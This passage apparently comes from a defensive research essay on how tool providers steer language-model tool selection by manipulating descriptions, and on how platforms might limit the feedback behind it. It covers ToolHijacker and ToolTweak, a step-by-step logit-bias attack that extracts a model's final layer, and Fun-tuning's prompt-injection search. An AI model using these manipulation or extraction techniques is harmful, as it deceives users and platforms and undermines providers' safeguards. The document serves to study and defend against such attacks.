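Text optimised on one model transfers when it also works on another. The clearest failure to transfer in the table is ToolHijacker's fall from 75% to 43% on Qwen2.5-Coder. Dai and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the text had adapted too closely to the practice model. ToolHijacker mostly revises a short command to choose the tool, so it can improve little except how well that command works on Llama. The Attractive Metadata Attack revises whole descriptions, and it lost almost nothing on average when the model changed.

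Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because ToolHijacker did better on GPT-5 than on the model it was tuned on. Models may also differ in how readily they follow commands inside a tool description. Dai and colleagues tried marking a description as important, without tuning it to any model, and this won 48% of requests on Llama but only 30% on Qwen2.5-Coder. But it did just as badly on Qwen3.8, where ToolHijacker held up well, so differences in how readily models follow such commands are at best part of the explanation.

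Shi and colleagues tested how well an attacker's text works when it is developed on one model (the surrogate) and used against another (the target). For one MetaTool task, they tried all 64 combinations of eight surrogates and eight targets. The lowest success rate was 70%, for text developed on Llama 2 7B, a small and old model, and used against Claude 3 Haiku. Text developed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 99.5% of requests on average.

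A second version of ToolHijacker uses the surrogate's internal calculations to choose individual words, and its success depended more on which surrogate was used. Llama 3 70B chose the attacker's tool for only 34% of requests when the surrogate was Llama 2 7B. With Llama 3 8B as the surrogate, the rate was at least 82% on every target model.

Success also depended on the amount of practice material. The second version won 32% of requests on GPT-4o with a single practice request and 98% with seven. The version that doesn't use internal calculations reached at least 92% even with one. When the versions had practised against only one rival, their success fell as the target's shortlist grew from one tool to five, by 50 points for the second version and 16 points for the other.

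This evidence suggests that transfer fails mainly when the practice was too narrow. A provider can fix that by using a stronger surrogate, more invented requests and more rivals, none of which requires data from the platform.

A provider may still not do as well on a real platform. In both studies, the researchers put together the lists that the models chose from and wrote the models' instructions. Dai and colleagues did put a harmless version of their server on an MCP platform and test it in Cline, a real AI client, which picked their tool every time, but the user was simulated. TSA also needs the user to have installed the tool already, which may be the hardest step for an unknown provider. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and on the most recent model in either study, Qwen3.8 from August 2026, TSA had one of its lower scores, 75% on both benchmarks. That is still a high rate for text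 that had not been tried on that model before.

### What only the platform holds

When the model picks another provider's tool for a real request, only the platform has the full record, including what the user asked, which tools the model considered and which one it picked. With enough of these records, the platform can work out how often the model picks each tool for real users, who have their own memories, preferences and installed tools.

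A provider starting from a plain description can probably do without that figure. If practice on a surrogate raises its selection rate from 20% to 80%, its calls will quadruple, and the provider will see the increase in its own log. The figure becomes more useful once the easy gains are gone and the provider is choosing between edits that would each raise the rate by a few points.

Usage data also becomes more useful when rivals are steering the model too. Dai and colleagues gave a model the original description and the text from five attacks at the same time. The model chose TSA's text for 50.4% of requests, about three times an even share but well below the 89% it had won against ordinary tools. A provider can copy its rivals' current listings into its surrogate, but it can't learn from public information which rivals are winning real requests, or which requests they are winning.

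Hidden defences are the other case where the platform's data would be hard to replace. Paraphrasing made the attack in ToolTweak less effective, but the attacker recovered some of the loss by watching the protected system's selection rates. A provider who doesn't know that a platform paraphrases won't include paraphrasing in its surrogate, and will learn from its log only that it got fewer calls than it hoped. Test requests could still reveal the effect if they go through the same system as everyone else's, so a platform would have to limit them as well as its own reports to keep the defence hidden.

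## Limiting how many answers a provider gets, and how detailed they are

A platform can restrict what a provider learns from usage reports and test requests by giving it fewer or less detailed answers. These two limits determine the provider's feedback budget, the number of informative answers it can get in a given period. An answer is informative if it helps the provider tell a better text from a worse one.

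### How much one answer can reveal

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits.

| What the provider receives | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its selection rate rose | 2 | 1 bit |
| Its rank among five tools | 5 | 2.3 bits |
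| Its selection rate as a whole percentage | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| The model's probability of choosing it for one request, to three decimals | 1,001 | 10 bits |
| Whether it won each of 100 requests | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits |

Most answers contain much less information than the maximum. A selection rate of 20% measured on 100 requests typically varies by about four points through chance alone, so part of the 6.7 bits is noise. The model's own probability is much less affected by chance. A provider needs about 1,700 requests per version to tell 24% from 20% by counting wins and losses. If it could read the probability directly, one request per version might be enough to see the change for that request.

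*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) gives the minimum number of answers an attacker needs to discover a hidden fact. If each answer reveals at most I bits about the fact, and the attacker's chance of error must be no greater than ε, the minimum is log₂(1/ε) / I. For a 1% chance of error, that is about 660 answers at 0.01 bits each, or about 66 at 0.1 bits.

Researchers tested three kinds of attack on seven language models, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Attackers who adapted each query to earlier answers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the model's answers. Seeing the probabilities behind the answers cut this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's reasoning cut it to a few dozen. Attackers who only rephrased their requests gained little from the extra information.

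For a provider that adapts, halving the information in each answer therefore has about the same effect as halving the number of answers. Either restriction lengthens the search by some factor, but if the search was short to begin with, even a large factor may not stop it.

### Copying a model through its public interface

Research on model extraction gives a good idea of how large that factor can be. Model extraction means copying a model, or part of one, by sending it requests and studying the answers. Much of this research goes back to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which describes attacks on online services where customers could train a model and then query it.

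Many of these models were logistic regressions. Such a model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and β the constant. Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. The attacker chose x and the service returned p, so each answer gives one linear equation in w and β. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries are normally enough to find them. For example, a model with 40 inputs takes 41 queries.

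Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they copied one model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries. Each copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. At Google's lowest price for such queries at the time, 50 cents per thousand, either attack would have cost less than a dollar.

The obvious defence was to return only the model's decision, such as "spam" or "not spam", and hide the probability. Against simple models with two possible decisions, the attack then needed 50 times as many queries, about 2,050 on average. Against models with more than two, it needed about 100 times as many, and an average of 26,000 queries produced copies that were over 99.9% accurate. Those queries would have cost only $13 at Google's price. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect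 on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than an attack without probabilities.

### Extracting one layer of a commercial language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that a similar attack worked on much larger systems. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary and gives likelier tokens higher scores. The model's final layer computes these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. The length of that list is the model's width, which companies often keep secret.

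OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also offered a setting called logit bias, which let a developer raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model from using a certain word. The attack combined the two:

1. Send a prompt and note the likeliest token, R.
2. Send the prompt again with a large bias B on four other tokens, so that those four and R fill the five places in the answer.
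3. Compare each of the four tokens with R. If y is a returned log probability and z an original score, then z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B for token i.
4. Repeat with four more tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries.
5. Do the same for many different prompts. Once the attacker has as many lists of scores as the model's width, any further list is a combination of earlier ones, and the point where this starts reveals the width.
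6. Use a standard matrix calculation on the same lists to recover the final layer itself, up to a linear transformation.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | about $2,000 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | about $8,000 (estimated) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. The attack copies only one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the rest of the model.

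OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer dated OpenAI's change to 3 March. After that, logit bias still affected which token the model picked, but no longer changed the log probabilities the interface returned. The developer had used the old behaviour to track the probabilities of chosen tokens, and asked for a way around the change.

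A slower attack remained possible. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the amount of bias needed reveals the token's score. Testing one token at a time takes about 10 queries per score. Testing many at once takes 3.7, about 15 times the quarter of a query that the original attack needed. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, with such limited answers, no attack could need fewer than half as many queries as this.

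*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently describes the same weakness. It estimates that collecting the necessary lists of scores for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $410 with log probabilities and $16,384 without them. After this first step, getting a full list of scores for a new prompt takes far fewer queries (about 800 instead of 20,000 when log probabilities are available). The attacker can also publish the results of the first step for others to use.

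Withholding usage data has the same problem. If one weather provider discovers that a certain phrase gets its tool called more often, it can sell or publish the phrase, and other providers can use it without any feedback of their own. The fixed passage of praise in the ToolTweak experiments spread from one study to another in much the same way.

Removing logit bias would have stopped every method known to Finlayson and colleagues, but they pointed out that developers also use it to block unwanted words and control the model's output. OpenAI still offers the setting on some models.

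### When honest developers need the same detail

Google faced a similar dilemma with its fine-tuning service, which trains Google's models further on a customer's own examples. The service reports a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the output the customer wants. Developers watch the loss to see whether training is working.

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could use these loss values to guide a search for effective prompt injections. The values were noisy and the service returned them in a shuffled order, but the attacks still succeeded 65–82% of the time on Google's Gemini models. In April 2025, Google restricted some of the training settings. It also made the service process at least four examples at a time, so that attackers could no longer match a loss value to a single input.

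Labunets and colleagues argue that there is no easy fix, because developers need detailed measurements and control over the settings for the same reason attackers do. The attackers' training jobs also looked like ordinary ones. A selection rate has the same problem, since a provider can use it to check whether any new text worked, regardless of its content. Google's solution was to keep reporting the loss but make it harder to link to individual examples. A platform could likewise report a selection rate without revealing which requests the tool was selected for.

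Some recent evidence suggests that leaving out one kind of information works better than making everything slightly worse. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of altering a large model's answers before a smaller model is trained on them, a process called distillation. Removing the reasoning and keeping only the final answer cut the smaller model's score on a maths test from 67.8% to 31.4%, but did not harm its coding. No other change did much damage. The smaller model scored 69.4% in maths after the most thorough rewording of the answers, slightly better than with the originals. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones lowered its conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 and barely affected maths or coding.

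The comparison with usage data is loose, because someone copying a model learns from thousands of full answers, whereas a provider may learn from a single percentage. Still, ToolTweak's results on DeepSeek fit the pattern: the attack's gain was about a third smaller when the attacker had no information about requests or rivals.

### Rate limits and split accounts

A simple way to limit the number of answers is a rate limit. Many services use a token bucket, in which each token permits one request. Suppose each account has a bucket that holds up to 60 tokens and gains one every minute. A user with a full bucket can send 60 requests at once, but after that only one per minute. A quota is simpler still, and sets a maximum number of requests per account per day or month.

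Under the token bucket in this example, a provider testing a small improvement would need about 27 hours to send the 1,700 requests for one version. Under a quota of 100 requests a day, it would need 17 days, but a provider with 17 accounts could finish in one day. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), which studies the extraction of text from language models, calls a cap on queries a natural defence, but only on the assumption that the company can tell who sent each query.

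Limiting a provider's answers can be very difficult in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, extracted Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. According to Just Security, a law and policy publication, OpenAI also told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

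Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of biased queries per prompt. To stop an attacker from spreading these queries over many accounts, the company would have to pool all its users' queries, which could threaten their privacy.

A provider testing a tool description is harder to stop than these AI companies, because it needs only a few thousand requests rather than millions. A handful of employees could send these from their personal accounts.

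Usage reports are easier to limit because they describe a particular published tool, so a provider can't get more of them by opening more accounts. To get more, the provider would have to publish several copies of the tool under different names. A platform can look for near-identical tools when it reviews them, and the copies would compete with each other for calls.

### Detecting test requests or making them expensive

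A platform can also use stateful detection, which means keeping a record of earlier requests and comparing new ones with it to find suspicious patterns. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is copying a particular skill.

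The method has had some success. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through their shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, although the campaign produced over 13 million exchanges.

The research evidence for such detectors is weaker. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often defeat them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that two well-known detectors, PRADA and SEAT, assume that a single account carries out the whole attack. Its own detector examines stretches of traffic that may mix many users. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences, including PRADA and SEAT, and found that their effectiveness varied by attack.

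A provider's test requests have a recognisable pattern. If a weather tool's description changes on Monday and 17 accounts each send 100 questions about the weather on Tuesday, the platform could connect the two. But the provider could have a language model reword the questions and spread them over a few weeks. To see a large improvement, such as a rise from 20% to 60%, it needs only about 20 requests per version, which is probably too few for any detector to notice.

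A platform also risks accusing honest developers, since OpenAI advises them to run the same set of prompts after every revision. A suspicious pattern would be a good reason to review the tool's description but a poor reason to ban its provider.

Another option is to make each request require more computation. In a proof-of-work scheme, the user's computer must solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a 2022 proposal by Dziedzic and colleagues that adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle. The proposal's main advantage is that honest users still get accurate answers, although their computers have to do some extra work.

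The extra cost would have to be very high to stop a determined attacker. *Caliber* (2026) notes that querying a language model is still far cheaper than training one, so a copier could absorb a large increase. A provider testing its description would pay even less. If the puzzle cost one cent per request, comparing two versions with 1,700 requests each would cost $34, and an ordinary user who sends 30 messages a day would pay $9 a month. At one dollar per request, the test would cost $3,400, which might deter a small provider, but hardly anyone would use the assistant. The platform could make puzzles harder only for accounts that send many similar requests, but the provider could split its requests between accounts again.

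### Limiting edits instead of reports

In model extraction, an attacker sends a query and gets an answer. A provider improving its tool's description does the equivalent when it edits the description and gets a report on how the new version performed. More reports on the same version would measure its selection rate more precisely but would not test new wording, so a platform can slow the provider by limiting edits even if it can't limit reports.

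This may be the more practical option because a provider can often get its own feedback from server logs or test accounts, whereas the platform can decide when the model starts to read a new description. To do this, the platform must store an approved copy of each description and show the model only that copy. If the model read the text straight from the provider's server, the provider could show different versions to different users without submitting an edit.

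ToolTweak's ten rounds show how much an edit limit might achieve. The first round measured the original text and each of the other nine measured a rewrite, so the attack took nine edits. In Sneh and colleagues' results for DeepSeek, the rate was at least 62% after the first rewrite and about 82% at the end. If the first rewrite reached exactly 62% and the later gains were equal, each of the other eight rewrites added about 2.5 points.

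| Edits allowed | Time from first to ninth rewrite | Average selection rate over the first nine months |
|---|---|---|
| One a day | 8 days | about 82% |
| One a month | 8 months | 72% |
| One every three months | 2 years | 64.5% |
| One in total | Never | 62% |

A limit of one edit a month would reduce this provider's 62-point gain by an average of 10 points. Even the strictest limit would leave it with about three times its original share, because the two rounds used for comparison need only one edit. A new provider could avoid even that edit by writing a persuasive description before it publishes the tool.

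A limit would slow the provider somewhat more than the table indicates, because some rewrites fail. A provider that can edit once a month and makes its description worse must keep that version until the next month. A platform could help honest developers undo mistakes by letting providers return to an earlier approved text at any time, but it should then count a switch back to the newer text as an edit. Otherwise, a provider could alternate between two versions as often as it liked and compare the results.

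Edit limits look more useful when the platform also rewrites descriptions in neutral language. ToolTweak's attacker needed another ten rounds to regain part of what it had lost to that defence. At one edit a month, those rounds would take most of a year, and the platform could change how it rewrites descriptions in the meantime.

The biggest weakness is that a provider could try hundreds of versions on a surrogate model and use its one edit to publish the best. The limit would then affect only the corrections the provider makes after seeing how real users' requests turn out.

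A provider with several tools could also try a different phrase on each one and use the best phrase for all of them. With ten tools and a limit of one edit per tool per month, it could run ten experiments a month. Limiting edits per company would prevent this, provided the platform checks who owns each developer account. Otherwise, the provider could split its tools between accounts, just as it could split its test requests.

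Finally, the platform would have to decide which changes count as edits. Honest developers need to fix broken tools quickly, so the platform might exempt changes to the parameter list, which often has to change when the software does. But this exemption would let providers keep experimenting with the part of the metadata that mattered most in the tests by Li and colleagues. A narrower exemption for urgent repairs would be safer, although someone would have to check that each repair was genuine.

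## Adding noise to the figures

When a platform adds noise to selection rates, a provider gets as many reports as before but learns less from each. How much less depends on how large the added noise is relative to the noise already in the rates.

### The noise already in a selection rate

Treat each relevant request as the toss of a weighted coin, which the weather tool wins with probability p. One toss has a variance of p(1 − p). If the tosses are independent, the share of wins in n of them has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one:

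SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At a true rate of 20%, the 4-point error on 100 requests shrinks to 0.4 points on 10,000.

When a provider compares two versions of its text, with n requests for each, the two variances add up:

SE of the difference = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

A provider that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm should ignore any difference smaller than 1.96 of these standard errors. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives:

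n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To distinguish 20% from 25%, the provider needs roughly 1,100 requests per version, because the bracket is 0.3475 and the squared difference is 0.0025. To distinguish 20% from 40%, it needs about 80 per version.

Collecting 1,100 requests takes less than three hours if the model considers a tool 10,000 times a day, but 22 days if it considers the tool 50 times a day. Chance therefore already slows small providers a good deal, at least when they are looking for small gains. Real data is also somewhat noisier than the formula implies, because one user may ask five similar questions in a row.

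Chance also inflates the best of many readings, as it probably did in ToolTweak's results. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in public rankings of AI models. It estimates that luck added 0.9 points to the leaders' score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

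### Differential privacy

The best-known way of adding noise to statistics is differential privacy, a guarantee that published results barely depend on any one person's data. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records. A method M of producing reports is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible reports:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. At ε = 0.01 the limit is about 1%, while at ε = 1 one person could make a result up to 2.7 times as likely.

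For a single number, the usual method is the Laplace mechanism. The platform works out the number's sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one person can change it. It then adds a random amount x from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides:

density of x = (ε / 2Δ) × e^(−ε|x| / Δ)

If one person's data moves the true number by Δ, the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the rule of thumb that a count has a sensitivity of 1, which assumes that each person appears in the count once. To protect someone who made up to 20 requests, the platform would need to add 20 times as much noise.

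### Hiding a five-point gain

Suppose the model considers the weather tool 10,000 times in a day and picks it 2,000 times. The platform adds Laplace noise to the 2,000 and publishes the result as a percentage.

| ε | Typical noise in the count | Typical noise in the selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 calls | 0.014 points |
| 0.1 | 14 calls | 0.14 points |
| 0.01 | 141 calls | 1.4 points |
| 0.003 | 471 calls | 4.7 points |

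At ε = 1, the added noise is about a thirtieth of the figure's sampling error, and a rise from 20% to 25% would still be obvious. The platform would have to reduce ε to around 0.003 to make the noise about as large as that rise.

Differential privacy is meant to protect individuals while letting analysts learn about the group, so this isn't a flaw in it. Dwork (2011) gives the example of a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums go up. The finding harms her, but it would have done so whether or not her data was in the study, so it doesn't count as a breach of her privacy. Likewise, the finding that "the new description wins 25% of requests" doesn't depend on any one user, so a differentially private report is designed to preserve it, even though it is the information a steering provider wants.

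A platform could still choose ε = 0.003, but the noise would affect the wrong providers. The Laplace mechanism adds noise of the same typical size to every tool's count. A typical error of 471 calls is only 0.05 points for a tool that the model considers a million times, but 47 points for one that it considers a thousand times. The largest providers would hardly notice the noise, while the smallest would get useless figures. To hide gains, the platform would do better to set the noise directly in percentage points.

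The platform would also have to obscure the number of times the model considered the tool. The provider's own server has an exact count of its calls, so the provider could divide that count by an exact denominator and ignore the noisy figure. If the model considered the tool 10,000 times and the provider knows that it received 2,000 calls, an error of five percentage points in the rate requires an error of about 2,500 in the 10,000, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.0006.

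### Averaging the noise away

If each daily report contains fresh noise, a provider can leave its text unchanged for several days and average the reports. Averaging k reports reduces the noise by a factor of √k. The table shows how long the provider in the example would need to do this at ε = 0.003 to have the same 80% chance of detecting a real change, if the noisy rate is its only information. Without added noise, one day's report would be enough in every row.

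| True change in selection rate | Requests needed per version, no added noise | Daily reports needed per version, with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 22% | 6,500 | 88 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,100 | 14 |
| 20% to 40% | 80 | 1 |
| 20% to 60% | 20 | 1 |

Noise of this size would slow fine-tuning, since a provider looking for two-point gains would need almost three months per version. But it would not hide the big early gains, such as the one from the first rewrite in ToolTweak's ten rounds, which a provider would see in the first report.

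Differential privacy accounts for repeated reports through a property called composition. If a platform publishes k reports about the same people, each with a guarantee of ε, the combined guarantee is kε. A tighter calculation lowers the total to roughly √k × ε, if the platform accepts a tiny probability that the guarantee fails. A platform can therefore set a total privacy budget and divide it among the reports. With a total of 0.003 and 14 reports, the kε rule gives each report an ε of about 0.0002 and typical noise of 66 points. Averaging all 14 would still leave an error of about 18 points, which is larger than the error in a single report that used the whole budget.

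This budget is kept separately for each user. If different people ask about the weather each day, each day's report uses up only those people's budgets, so the platform can publish a report every day without weakening anyone's privacy guarantee. But the provider is measuring the same description throughout, so it can average the reports to reduce the noise. To prevent this, the platform would have to keep a budget for each provider or each version of the description, which the usual accounting does not do.

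Persistent noise is a more direct answer. The platform draws one random offset and keeps using it, instead of drawing a new one for each report. If the tool keeps the same offset forever, a provider can cancel it out by subtracting last month's rate from this month's, so the offset has to change whenever the text does and stay fixed otherwise. The platform could do this by calculating the offset from the text and a secret key. Even after a year, the provider would then have no better reading of that version.

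Even so, persistent noise reduces the benefit of trial and error but does not eliminate it. Suppose a provider tries ten versions whose true rates typically differ from their average by 2.5 points, and keeps the one with the best measured rate. If the true rates and the errors both follow a bell curve, the provider would gain about 3.8 points over the average version with exact figures, and about 1.8 points with persistent errors of typically 4.7 points.

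A provider could also republish the same description several times with trivial edits, such as a moved comma, get a new offset each time, and average the results. A limit on edits would slow this down. The offsets would also hurt honest developers, because one whose good description drew an unlucky offset would see a poor figure for as long as the description stayed up.

### The reusable holdout

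Statisticians have also studied what happens when someone keeps adjusting their work in response to the answers they get. In machine learning, a developer usually trains a model on one set of data and tests it on another, called the holdout set. The first test is fair, but if the developer keeps changing the model in response to its score and retesting it on the same data, the model gradually adapts to the quirks of that set. Its score rises while its performance on new data stays the same.

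Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a method for using a holdout set many times. The developer never sees the holdout data and can only submit questions about it, such as the accuracy of a model. An algorithm called Thresholdout handles each question as follows:

1. It calculates the answer on the training data and on the holdout data.
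2. It checks whether the two differ by more than a threshold, such as 0.01, plus some Laplace noise.
3. If they don't, it returns the training answer, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout answer with Laplace noise and deducts one from a budget, B.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With high probability, every answer given before the budget B runs out is within a chosen distance τ of the truth. The number of holdout examples needed for m questions grows in proportion to log m / τ², multiplied by roughly √B. The developer can therefore ask a very large number of questions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. The proof relies on composition, which holds even when each question depends on the previous answers.

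Dwork and colleagues tested the method on random data with 10,000 examples in each set and 10,000 variables, none of them connected to the labels, so no model could do better than 50% on new data. When a developer used the ordinary holdout set both to choose 500 variables and to test the resulting model, the reported accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, it stayed close to the true 50%. In a second test, 20 of the variables were connected to the labels, and the developer could still find a good model.

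### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler method for competitions with a public leaderboard that shows each team's best score so far. The organiser chooses a margin η. If a team's new entry beats its previous best score by more than η, the team sees the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, the team sees its old score again.

This works because it releases little information. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.05, a team can see its score improve at most about 20 times, however many entries it submits. For k submissions and n test examples, a suitable margin keeps the error in the best score below a constant times (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), with high probability.

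To show why ordinary leaderboards need this, Blum and Hardt describe an attack that requires no skill. The attacker submits random guesses at the hidden yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined guess scores much better than chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on other data. When the leaderboard reports exact scores, this false improvement grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples, so going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies it by ten. On a test set of 4,000 examples, the same increase raises the Ladder's error limit by only about 13%.

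The Ladder also did little harm to honest teams. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real entries in a photo competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. A few teams in the top ten swapped places, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

Both versions of the problem resemble a platform's, but these methods only partly address it. They stop a contestant from fitting the test set, so that the reported score matches the true one. A steering provider doesn't exploit a gap between those scores. When its new description raises the selection rate from 20% to 25%, the model does choose the tool more often, and will do so for new users too. A reusable holdout would confirm that the gain is real, which helps the provider. The gap that matters here is between how often the model picks the tool and how good the tool is, and neither method measures that.

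A platform could still borrow the Ladder to limit information. With a margin of five points, a weather provider at 20% would see no change after an edit that raised its rate to 23% or one that reduced it to 14%, so an honest developer wouldn't know that the latest update had damaged the listing. The protection also weakens if a provider has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt offer a more conservative version that compares each entry with the whole leaderboard and doesn't depend on each team having only one account, though it would show a provider even less about its own progress.

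Thresholdout and the Ladder would fit better if a platform ran its own quality test, such as checking tools' answers to a fixed set of weather questions. A provider could then cheat by tuning its tool to those questions, and either method would make that harder.

### Unequal feedback on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, shows what happens when some companies get much more feedback than others. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies had tested many private variants of a model and published only the best. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, whereas no academic laboratory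 tested any during the period the study covered.

Singh and colleagues ran a small test of how much this helps. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both plausible candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlapped in both cases, so the experiment shows that such gaps can occur but gives little evidence of their usual size.

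The size of the advantage is disputed. The study's simulation suggests a gain of 50 to 100 points from 10 or 20 variants, although its text gives inconsistent figures. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) puts the gain from 27 variants at 32 to 56 points on a set of 4,676 contests, depending on the evaluation set-up.

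Similar variants give less of an advantage than independent ones because they tend to be lucky or unlucky together. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants give the same advantage as between 5 and 19 independent ones in the cases they considered. The same should apply to a provider that tests 27 slight rewordings of one description. However, the calculation assumes a fixed set of variants, so it doesn't cover a developer that writes each new variant in response to the last score.

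LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes two parts of the gain a company gets from picking the best of several variants. Some of it is luck, which fades as new votes come in, and the rest is real, because some variants do win more votes than others. This distinction matters more for steering than any of the estimates above. LMArena considers the real gain a benefit, and The Decoder quotes its statement that helping models optimise for people's preferences is "a positive thing". LMArena's main remedy addresses only the luck. If a company has tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena will mark the score as provisional until the released model collects 2,000 new votes.

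On a tool platform, the real gains cause the trouble. Fresh data would correct a provider's lucky reading, but a description that really does attract the model would keep its advantage. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time, and publishing every score. Such a limit restricts real gains as well as lucky ones, much as an edit limit would.

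The study also suggests that the requests themselves can be more useful than the scores. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with different shares from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a test made from Arena users' requests, the copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B. The copy with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but it did slightly worse than the copy with none on MMLU, a general knowledge test. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the live leaderboard. Requests are also much more powerful as training data than as a guide for writing a tool description.

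Restricting this data proved difficult because companies that run their own models receive every request the Arena sends them, while those whose models run on someone else's servers can ask for only 20% of the data involving their models. The companies with the most feedback also tend to have the most money and the best models, so the Arena can't isolate the effect of withholding data. But it does show that a restriction can favour large companies if they have another way to get the data.

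### Noise against attacks on image classifiers

More direct experiments on noise come from image recognition. In a query-based attack, the attacker makes a small change to a photo, sends it to a classifier and reads the confidence score for the right label. The attacker keeps the change if the score has fallen, and repeats this until the classifier mislabels the photo. A steering provider's optimisation loop is similar, except that the attacker can send thousands of queries in a few minutes.

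Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added a little random noise to each photo before classifying it. They reported that this neutralised most of the eight attacks they tried and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary photos. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed that such results were too optimistic, because the attackers hadn't adapted to the noise.

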